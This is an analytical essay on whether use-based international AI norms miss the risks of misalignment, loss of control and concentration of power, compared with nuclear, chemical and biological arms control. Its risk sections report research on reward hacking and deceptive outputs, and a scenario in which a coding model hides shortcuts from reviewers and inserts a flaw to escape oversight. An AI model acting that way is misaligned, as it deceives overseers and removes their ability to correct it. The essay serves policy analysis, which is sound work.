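# Do limits on particular uses of AI leave its central risks unaddressed?

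## The dispute and its terms

Most of the limits on artificial intelligence (AI) that states have proposed to one another concern how people use it. The proposals cover weapons that choose their own targets, mass surveillance, and the role of machines in launching nuclear missiles. Each forbids or limits AI for a particular purpose but leaves states free to build whatever systems they like. Critics object that the gravest dangers of advanced AI come from general capability itself, whatever its purpose, because developers could fail to control their systems or the systems might give their owners more power than anyone can check. Defenders reply that rival states will accept no other kind of limit, and that a narrow agreement can lead to a broader one.

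The disagreement matters for how governments use their scarce negotiating time. If the critics are right, states could sign and keep every agreement on use now under discussion and still face the dangers that worry the critics most. If the defenders are right, a government that holds out for a limit on capability will get no limit at all. In the worst case, both would be right, and the only rules states could agree on would miss the main dangers.

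### Rules on use, on capability and on developers

A *use norm* is a rule or shared expectation that people must not use AI for a particular purpose, whatever the system can do. It may be written into a treaty or unwritten, like the nuclear taboo, the expectation that no state will use a nuclear weapon. A *capability limit* restricts which AI systems anyone may build, train or run, whatever they intend to do with them. Proposals for such limits are often based on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

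A *developer rule* is a requirement for how an AI company trains, tests, secures and runs its models, including before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, include "entity" governance among the approaches that extend beyond individual models. They argue that AI systems increasingly improve through changes outside the base model, so checks on a model before its release catch less of the risk.

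These kinds of rule can overlap. An agreement never to let AI automate AI research would be a use norm in form, because it names a purpose. But in practice it would bind almost only AI developers, and an inspector would have to enforce it inside their offices.

The difference between use and capability would matter little if every AI system did one job. Banning the use of a machine that can only pick targets comes close to banning the machine. A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks, so its developers don't fix its uses when they build it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how these models are made. Developers train a base model on an immense body of text, images or other data, refine it with further training, and then combine it with other software into a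 product. The same base model can go into many products. A use norm prohibits one use of the model but does not remove the model itself.

### The dangers in question

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, the developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. In both experiments the fault arose during training, before the question of how anyone would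 use the system came up.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developer's objectives stays controllable, and that sufficient safeguards might also keep a system that does not under control.

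People can lose control of AI without any system resisting its overseers. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and also the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

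Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real deployment, and all of them tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which Uuk and colleagues place a generation behind the frontier. Their assessment also left out passive loss of control. Critics who appeal to loss of control therefore rely on well-developed theory but on experimental evidence that is still thin.

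*Concentration of power* here means that a small group uses AI to gain control over others, and existing checks can no longer reverse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes one way this could happen. As AI automates more actions in the world, a bad actor depends less on the help of people who could refuse. Power could also concentrate without a bad actor. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that the cost of data and computation favours a few large firms, and that a firm with a transformative system may pull increasingly far ahead of its competitors.

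### How researchers sort the risks, and where rules can act

Researchers usually classify AI risks by whether somebody meant harm. Emery‑Xu and colleagues use Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's terms. *Misuse* is harm by a malevolent actor who abuses the technology, *accident* is unintended harm from developing or deploying it, and *structural risk* comes from changes in the surrounding environment or incentives, such as a higher risk of war. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from ordinary mistakes because normal safety engineering works well against mistakes, whereas a misaligned system may act as an adversary. They warn that real cases mix the types. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company.

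The three schemes thus class misalignment as an accident, a malfunction or a separate category, but none treats it as misuse. The chart of risks in Emery‑Xu and colleagues' paper lists "killer robots" under misuse and misaligned, power-seeking AI under accident. International talks on use have concentrated on dangers like killer robots. The paper quotes Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who complained that attention to accident and misuse favours measures aimed at the "last causal step", when the chain of causes is often much longer.

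Rules can act at three stages of that chain, which Emery‑Xu and colleagues call development, proliferation (the spread of the technology to others) and deployment. A capability limit acts on development, an export control on chips acts on proliferation, and a use norm acts on deployment. Developer rules apply during development and often after it. *Internal deployment*, in which a developer runs a model for its own work before or without public release, does not fit the sequence neatly, because the model is already in use although no customer has access to it. Outsiders know little about this stage.

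Acting early has practical advantages. Far fewer organisations can afford to train an advanced model than to run one, so regulators have fewer parties to watch, and if an early rule fails there is still time to try another. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that the people who rate the danger highest tend to favour the earliest stage. But they also explain that states prefer to wait because development is harder to monitor than deployment, and harder to reverse once somebody discovers a violation.

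### The argument from coverage

The *argument from coverage* is the claim that use norms, even if everyone obeyed them, would not address the most serious risks of advanced AI. It has the following steps.

1. A use norm binds someone who chooses a purpose for an AI system, and it works by ruling out certain choices.
2. Some serious harms from advanced AI can happen although nobody has chosen a forbidden purpose.
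3. Full compliance with a use norm prevents only those harms that require a forbidden choice.
4. Full compliance with use norms therefore leaves the other harms standing.

To draw the stronger conclusion that use norms miss the *most* serious risks, a critic must also claim that the harms these norms leave unaddressed include the worst ones. That claim is a judgement about likelihood and severity, and it does not follow from the logic of the argument.

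*Signals in the Noise* (2026) makes a related point about domestic law. It says that rules that sort AI by risk tier or application mainly address foreseeable misuse and safety failures, and were not designed for systemic misalignment or emergent autonomous behaviour. This claim, which the paper takes from a 2021 article, concerns the rules' purpose rather than their effects. The policy writers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and hold that nobody can deal with misalignment at the point of use.

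The weakest step is the third, the claim that only harms requiring a forbidden choice disappear. Loss of control depends partly on where people put a system, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do, the three features Bengio and colleagues single out. A norm that keeps AI away from nuclear launch would also keep a misaligned AI away from it, making one of the worst consequences of misalignment less likely without fixing the misalignment. So the critics overstate their case if they say that use norms do *nothing* about misalignment. But this reply helps only where the harm requires a forbidden setting. A system with broad permissions on a company's own servers might cause grave harm in a setting that every use norm allows.

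A defender of use limits can also point out that some routes to loss of control involve a choice, such as deliberately releasing an autonomous system, and that a norm could forbid such a release. More ordinary choices are harder to forbid. Writing software is one purpose for which people use AI, for example, and no state is proposing to ban that use.

### One model in three places

An invented example shows how much a use norm covers. A company trains a general-purpose model, and during training human raters reward answers that look right to them. The model becomes better at producing convincing answers than correct ones, and nobody notices. Three groups then use it. A hospital has it summarise records and propose doses. A targeting cell, the military staff who decide what to strike, has it rank possible targets from drone footage. The company's own research team has it write code and run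 experiments for the next model.

The research team's arrangement resembles a scenario that Shah and colleagues describe, in which a coding system is rewarded each time the company deploys code it wrote. The system learns to take shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to catch. The developers come to trust it and give it wider permissions, and it then inserts a flaw that lets it deploy later code without oversight.

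Suppose all states ban autonomous targeting, so no AI may select and strike a target unless a person has decided on that strike. Suppose also that everyone obeys the ban.

| Harm | Where it arises | Does the ban reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system kills people whom no human chose as targets | Targeting cell | Yes |
| An officer approves a wrong target because the model's reasons look convincing | Targeting cell | No, since a person decided |
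| A plausible but wrong dose injures a patient | Hospital | No |
| The model escapes oversight on the company's own computers | Research team | No |
| The company's heads, who now need few staff, gain power that nobody can check | Research team, later elsewhere | No |
| A ruler replaces soldiers who might refuse an order with machines | Armed forces | In part, since the machines may not strike on their own |

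The ban helps in the first row and, to a lesser extent, in the last, where it protects a human check on power. It does not prevent the officer's error, because the officer complied with it. Bengio and colleagues call the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny *automation bias*, and requiring a person to decide does not eliminate it. The fault in the model remains in all three places because the ban does not affect how the company trained it.

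A developer rule requiring thorough testing before any use, including internal use, might catch that fault and so protect the hospital, the soldiers and the laboratory at once. A capability limit might have prevented the company from training the model. But neither would necessarily stop an army from handing its strikes to an older, weaker model that the limit permits, because even a weak model can be used to choose targets, though it may choose them badly. These rules therefore leave gaps, as use norms do, and a state worried only about machines killing without a human decision would have good reason to want a use norm.

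### The argument from feasibility

The *argument from feasibility* contains two claims that its defenders often run together. One is about what rivals will accept:

1. Restraint between rivals lasts only if each side accepts it and has some assurance that the others are keeping it.
2. Rivals will not accept limits on what they may build, because a cheat could gain a decisive advantage and because inspection would expose their secrets.
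3. A use norm costs them less, since each side keeps its systems and gives up only one way of using them.
4. Use norms are therefore the only restraint that rivals will accept.

The other is about what happens afterwards:

1. A narrow agreement creates working habits, institutions and some trust between the parties.
2. These make the next agreement easier to reach, including one with a wider scope.
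3. Use norms therefore make capability limits or developer rules more likely later on.

Either claim can be true without the other. Rivals might accept only use norms and never move beyond them, or use norms might help bring about broader limits that rivals could also have reached more directly. The claims conflict if the first has no time limit, because if rivals will never accept anything beyond a use norm, no use norm can lead them to something broader. They are consistent if only use norms are acceptable now and having them will change what is acceptable later.

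The historical record offers considerable support for the first claim. Emery‑Xu and colleagues listed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They also explain that AI may be harder to inspect than explosives, because a cyber weapon loses most of its value when a rival learns about it, while shells are just as useful after inspectors count them. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a state which slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so sustained restraint of almost any kind implies a need for international verification. It also argues that to steer AI development, for instance by requiring certain safety techniques in training, a state would need largely the same means of monitoring as to halt it. If so, rules for developers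 may face much the same difficulty as capability limits when rivals expect one another to prove compliance.

The historical record leaves room for more than norms of use. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, which combines norms of use with non-proliferation, as in the treaty that restricts nuclear weapons to a few states. Non-proliferation is a capability limit for the countries outside that group, and the great powers agreed to it because it mainly restricted others. Their willingness to limit themselves may also change over time. A state that does not know whether it would win or lose a race has reason to limit the race, but that reason weakens as its lead becomes clear, so a proposal that fails in one decade might have succeeded in an earlier one.

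The claim that use norms grow has less support. Emery‑Xu and colleagues use "stepping stones" to mean national standards that a few countries adopt and gradually harmonise with others. Such standards gain members, but that does not show that a rule about use turns into a rule about what states may build. Governments might instead sign a use norm, tell the public that they have dealt with AI, and stop there. Only the record of actual agreements can show which of these happens.

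### Three questions for any case

One can test both arguments on an actual rule by asking what it would prevent if everyone obeyed it, whether rivals could agree on it and check one another's compliance, and whether it led to anything broader.

The question about full compliance tests the argument from coverage by assuming that everyone follows the rules. Better enforcement may remedy harm caused by people breaking a rule, but harm that would occur even if everyone obeyed calls for a different rule.

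The argument from feasibility depends on both agreement between states and the ability to check compliance, but one can exist without the other. States sometimes sign agreements that nobody can verify, because a breach would not hurt them much. Their willingness to sign is then weak evidence of how they would treat a limit on something they consider decisive.

A "broader" rule is one that restricts possessing a technology, building it or running a company that builds it, rather than only using it. More signatures on the same text do not make a rule broader. A broad rule can also follow a narrow one without resulting from it, since the same war or scare may have produced both. Better evidence that the first led to the second would be an institution or inspection method that the later rule took over from the earlier one, or negotiators who say that the first agreement made the second possible.

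## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: bans on use and bans on possession

Over about the last century, rival states have tried to ban both the use and the possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear powers have never signed a general ban on using nuclear weapons, though a strong unwritten norm against their use has developed. States banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925 and their possession decades later. The nuclear case shows that a norm against use can leave arsenals in place, while the chemical and biological cases are the best evidence that such a norm can expand to cover possession.

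### The taboo on nuclear use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) attributes part of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. By "taboo", Tannenwald means people's belief that such use is wrong, not the fact that nobody has done it. The taboo does not stop the nuclear powers from owning the weapons or preparing openly to fire them.

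Few people held this belief in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and the US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in future wars. Tannenwald traces the change to several causes. President Harry Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs and kept sole authority over their use. In 1948 a United Nations commission placed atomic weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, alongside lethal chemical and biological weapons. From 1954, fear of fallout from hydrogen bomb tests drove a protest movement across North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union also campaigned against nuclear weapons; it had the larger conventional army, so a norm against nuclear use would constrain the Americans more.

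In October 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the American government had to find a way to "remove the taboo" on using nuclear weapons, and for several years the administration tried to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were ordinary munitions. By 1957 Dulles had conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept their use in local wars. American leaders became more willing to accept formal limits in the 1960s, once both superpowers could destroy each other and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened them.

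Some scholars explain the same record without a taboo, usually by deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, replies that deterrence cannot account for restraint against enemies who had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam, or Argentina in the Falklands war. The political scientist Scott Sagan instead describes a tradition, which leaders keep out of prudence and fear of setting a precedent. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judge it mainly by its military usefulness. This is a problem for Tannenwald's argument that public opinion does much to restrain leaders. But much of her evidence comes from records of what officials said to one another while deciding, which a survey of citizens does not measure.

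Russia's war in Ukraine has strained the norm. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) judges the risk of nuclear war between great powers to be the highest since the Cold War. Some media counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and the end of 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers most of them frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces.

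The history of the nuclear taboo does not fit the argument from feasibility well, because the United States saw the norm as a serious burden and opposed it. Much of the pressure for the norm came from protesters and from countries without nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats regularly proposed a formal ban on nuclear use in the 1940s and 1950s, and most Western governments rejected one unless verified disarmament came with it. Those governments later signed treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of the weapons and the number of missiles, so the nuclear powers found it harder to agree on a written ban on use than on several limits on the weapons themselves.

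### Arsenals, accidents and false alarms

The number of nuclear warheads grew for four decades while the taboo against their use took hold. It peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, of which about 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Tannenwald argues that the taboo helped stabilise deterrence between the superpowers by surrounding it with shared practices and expectations. If so, the taboo made it easier for them to accept large arsenals.

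Perfect obedience to the taboo on using nuclear weapons would not have prevented an accident. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) summarises a declassified report on the accident from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. According to the report, both bombs were set to "safe", but the crash set off mechanical steps that normally need a person, so the arming sequence began in both. One bomb came close to exploding, and the switch that stopped it was highly vulnerable. The impact turned the other bomb's switch to "armed".

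On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders might have fired believing they were retaliating, which the taboo on first use does not forbid. People who want humans to keep control of nuclear launch decisions often cite this case.

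The taboo may still have helped a little, because an officer who expects the other side never to strike first has more reason to doubt a warning of an attack. Tannenwald sees such an expectation behind the crisis agreements of the period, which were based on the assumption that neither superpower meant to use nuclear weapons, or that any detonation would be unintended. This expectation makes a false alarm less dangerous but does not correct the satellite fault that causes it.

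Engineers and negotiators dealt with these dangers by other means. In the early years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, military commanders might have been able to use nuclear weapons without an order from the president. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations fitted electronic locks, called permissive action links, so that nobody could fire a weapon without a code. These locks guard against unauthorised use but would not necessarily have prevented an accident like the one at Goldsboro. To prevent such accidents, designers later isolated the firing circuit from stray electricity with switches that open only to a specific signal, and added components that fail early in a fire and disable the bomb.

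Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the United States shared its lock technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI, a safety technology that a country would be as keen for its competitors to use as to use itself. Neither country had much reason to object to locks, which made each side's weapons safer for both without reducing either arsenal. The two countries also agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline for leaders to speak directly in a crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other of accidents that might start a war.

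Treaties limiting the number of weapons came more slowly. A 1972 US–Soviet agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, a 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range arsenals. The end of the Cold War explains much of the decline in warheads, and in 1991 both governments also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons under parallel promises rather than a treaty. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) find in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the United States and Russia still hold about 86 percent of all warheads. The two countries' last treaty limiting numbers expired on 5 February 2026 (GIS Reports, *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse*).

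These treaties are counterexamples to the strict form of the argument from feasibility, because rivals accepted limits on weapons they considered decisive. But they did so only after each side had built enough weapons to destroy the other, and the treaties let both sides keep enough to do so. Accepting such limits is easier than promising not to build a decisive technology at all.

### The 1946 argument against outlawing the bomb

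Before the taboo existed, American officials considered whether a promise not to use atomic weapons could keep anyone safe. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their study, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that relying on a simple agreement to outlaw the use of atomic weapons would be unrealistic, even with international inspection.

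*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) starts from the fact that much of the work is the same whether a country wants power stations or bombs. It mines uranium, refines it, and enriches it or makes plutonium from it. If every country may do this and promises only not to make bombs, each must rely on the others' good faith, which no government can comfortably do when a surprise atomic attack would be devastating. Each begins to suspect the others and so has a motive to start a secret programme, and the promise could collapse even if all sides sincerely meant to keep it.

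The consultants then asked whether inspectors could provide the missing assurance. They estimated that a single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and learn industrial secrets. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory without understanding how it worked. Yet few able scientists would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith. The consultants still considered inspection vital, but only as part of a system that gave inspectors less to look for.

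The consultants proposed controlling the dangerous activities themselves. An international authority would own and run all uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and would carry out the research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would break the rule, whatever they meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would not need to prove a warlike purpose. Countries and companies could still do work that could not easily yield a bomb, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. The consultants wanted these activities to stay safe whatever their operators' motives were, but accepted that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as the science advanced.

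This is an early form of the argument from coverage. The consultants feared that governments would lie about their purposes, while critics of limits on AI use also fear harm that nobody intends. A rule on activities can address both because it applies regardless of motive.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, took it to the United Nations in June 1946 with his own changes. He wanted violators to face guaranteed punishment, with no Security Council veto in such cases. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a convention that would ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing bombs within three months, with controls to follow later. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether disarmament or control should come first, as well as about the veto. Under the American plan, the United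 States would keep its bombs until international control was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its chance of catching up. Barnard and colleagues had deliberately left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The Soviet Union was also well into its own bomb programme and tested its first weapon in August 1949. In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

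Defenders of use limits can fairly cite this failure, since the main rival would not accept the plan that covered the danger best. But the Soviet counter-proposal to outlaw the weapons also failed, so the episode does not show that outlawing them could have been achieved instead.

Later history also partly refutes the consultants, who were too pessimistic about inspecting countries that have promised not to have bombs, at least where stronger states back the inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors check nuclear plants that remain in national hands, and most countries that could have built a bomb have not done so. Emery‑Xu and colleagues regard this pairing of non-proliferation with norms of use as a strong precedent. But nobody has tested inspection on the great powers in the way the consultants had in mind, because the treaty lets those powers keep their weapons.

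The 1946 consultants' reasoning carries over to AI only if something plays the part of uranium. Klyman and Piliero see a parallel in the large numbers of advanced chips that developers need to train a leading model. But they point out that no separate "mode" divides peaceful AI from harmful AI, and that people can copy a finished model freely once it is public. They therefore recommend limits on behaviour where governments cannot contain the technology. Their precedents include the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, and the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to station nuclear weapons in orbit. Klyman and Piliero face much the same problem as the consultants, that one technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The consultants could rely on a rare ore without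 which nobody could make a bomb. Chips may play that role in the training of new leading models, but not for models already in circulation.

### From banning use to banning possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but it did not forbid countries to develop, make or store them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the Protocol close to a promise not to use gas first. They kept large stocks so they could retaliate. The main powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, but Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having ratified the Protocol, and Japan, which had not ratified it, used chemical and biological weapons in China.

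Two later treaties banned the weapons themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened in 1993, forbid countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire these weapons and require them to destroy any they have. These broader bans followed the 1925 Geneva Protocol's narrower ban on use by 47 years for biological weapons and 68 years for chemical ones.

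The decisive step toward a ban on possessing biological weapons came in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced them and ordered the American stock destroyed. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned their use, and did so only in 1975, together with the new Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, but were cheap enough to help poorer enemies. Britain had already proposed to deal with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more, and this made an agreement easier. The norm against use helped in other countries and gave the convention's drafters a starting point, but the United States, the leading supporter of the ban on possession, acted mainly because it had lost interest in the weapons.

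The chemical case gives better evidence that the ban on use helped to produce the ban on possession. The 1972 convention obliged its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. When Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, other states could accuse it of breaking the Protocol, and United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks. In January 1989 about 150 states met in Paris for a conference on the Protocol, where they reaffirmed the ban on use and called for an early treaty banning development, production and storage.

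The Protocol made the broader treaty easier to justify, but a change in relations between the superpowers made it possible to sign. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections anywhere on its territory, which it had long resisted. The Cold War then ended, and the two countries with the largest stocks of chemical weapons no longer needed them to fight each other in Europe. The chemical industry also helped to design inspections it could tolerate. Without these changes, the talks might have dragged on, as they had since the early 1970s.

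Compliance depended heavily on each treaty's design. The biological convention has no inspection agency, as Klyman and Piliero note. Soon after it opened for signature, the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, began vastly expanding its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 that such suspicion would push governments into secret work.

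Extending the ban from use to possession protected people only when somebody could check compliance. The chemical convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects both military stocks and civilian factories. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying the world's last declared stockpile. Investigators have found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention, but the convention still removed tens of thousands of tonnes of poison that the Geneva Protocol had allowed countries to keep.

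### Banning things by their purpose

The drafters of both conventions had to deal with substances that have both peaceful and military uses, and AI presents a similar difficulty. Factories make chlorine for cleaning water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Manufacturers use phosgene, another gas from that war, to make plastics. A list of banned substances would have seriously harmed industry and missed any poison not yet invented.

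The chemical and biological weapons conventions both ban materials according to their purpose, an approach called the *general-purpose criterion*. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and is held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The biological convention similarly bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective ends. The chemical convention also lists particular chemicals to guide inspections, but its ban covers unlisted chemicals too.

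The criterion combines a test of purpose with a test of physical evidence. Intentions are hard to see, but an inspector can ask why a pesticide company holds ten tonnes of a nerve agent. The company cannot justify the stockpile by claiming a peaceful aim if the amount makes no sense for that aim.

The criterion transfers quite well to deliberate misuse of AI. A state that uses an AI model to design a new nerve agent for its army already violates the chemical convention, because the ban on development applies whatever tools are used. Negotiators could write a similar clause against developing or holding AI systems for other forbidden purposes, and better models would not make it obsolete. Physical evidence would be less useful to inspectors, however. They can sometimes infer a chemical's purpose from its amount, but they could not do this with an AI model, because the same copy can write a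 sales letter and plan an attack.

Misalignment defeats the criterion at an earlier point. A company whose research model escapes its oversight, as in the example of one model in three places, has a permitted purpose and ordinary quantities of everything it needs. An inspector who asked about the company's intentions would get an honest answer and find no violation. Even if the model could be said to have the forbidden purpose, the conventions bind states and, through national law, people and companies, who can change their plans to obey a rule. A ban on purposes does not specify how a developer should prevent a purpose it never chose.

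In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the medical school in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the building. The Biological Weapons Convention did not cover the leak because the research was peaceful. Governments responded with stricter rules for laboratories, and the World Health Organization persuaded most countries to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to one of two approved centres. The corresponding measures for AI would be rules for developers and limits on who may hold certain systems.

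One part of the criterion might still help against misalignment. The biological convention requires a "justification", so holders must account for what they have. A rule for AI could similarly require developers to show, before running a powerful model, that it is safe enough for the intended work. But that would be a developer rule, and its effect would depend on the safety evidence it required, whatever the developer's purpose.

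### How narrow bans can help or hinder

A narrow ban can help countries prepare a broader one by giving its members a reason to meet again, as they did in Paris in 1989, and by helping scientists learn how to detect violations.

Stigma can also spread from one weapon to another, or from the use of a weapon to the weapon itself. After 1945 American officials worried that reports of radiation sickness from Japan would lead people to class the atomic bomb with poison gas, which many already considered inhumane. The United Nations definition of 1948 did put them in one category. The taboo on using nuclear weapons later helped to halt American work on two kinds of nuclear device. In the 1960s and 1970s some American officials wanted to use nuclear explosions for peaceful engineering, such as digging canals. Tannenwald reports that their opponents feared this would accustom the world to nuclear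 blasts and weaken the inhibition on using them in war. There were also doubts about feasibility and environmental effects, and the United States gave up the idea. President Jimmy Carter shelved the neutron bomb, a small weapon with less blast and more radiation, after a public outcry that Tannenwald thinks cannot be explained without the taboo.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, proposes stigma as a model for AI. He suggests that states begin with narrow military matters such as autonomous weapons, targeted killing and intelligence-gathering, though he thought even this unlikely at the time. He observes that nuclear weapons belong to military security, whereas AI reaches into nearly every part of society, so governments would struggle to agree on what to condemn. Disapproval of a weapon can also spread easily because people recognise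 the weapon. Most people would not connect a coding model on a company's own servers with an autonomous weapon, because it does not look like one.

A narrow ban can also make a broader rule harder to achieve. Tannenwald describes how a taboo may shield some weapons from criticism by focusing attention on others; the horror of nuclear weapons can make heavy conventional bombing seem acceptable by comparison. A treaty may also satisfy the public, so that people stop demanding the broader rule.

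The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a good test of this worry because it banned part of an activity and left the rest legal. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue them underground. They had discussed a complete ban, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted at least seven. A partial ban needed no inspectors because the banned tests were much easier to detect from outside a country.

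The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, as the treaty required. Fallout declined, even though France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty did little to slow the testing of new weapons, as the Arms Control Association's yearly tally of tests shows.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 347 | 221 | 568 |
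| 1964–1992 | 683 | 494 | 1,177 |
| Six years to the end of 1963 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| Following six years | 275 | 94 | 369 |

The two countries carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before, but over a longer period. Comparing the six years before the treaty with the six years after is fairer, and shows that tests fell by about 8 percent, with Soviet tests falling and American tests rising. This comparison is still rough, because the earlier six years include a voluntary pause of nearly three years and a burst of tests in 1961 and 1962.

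Public pressure fell after the treaty. Tannenwald finds that fear of fallout had stimulated the largest protests, and the treaty removed most of that fear without removing the weapons. But she attributes the movement's decline to the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. The historian Paul Boyer dated the slump in American activism from 1963 and gave several causes, including Vietnam and a feeling that the treaty had made the world safer. The war cannot easily explain the start of the slump, because the United States sent its first combat units to Vietnam in March 1965, about a year and a half after the treaty. Relief after the treaty was probably one of several causes. Its effect was temporary, and a large movement returned in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

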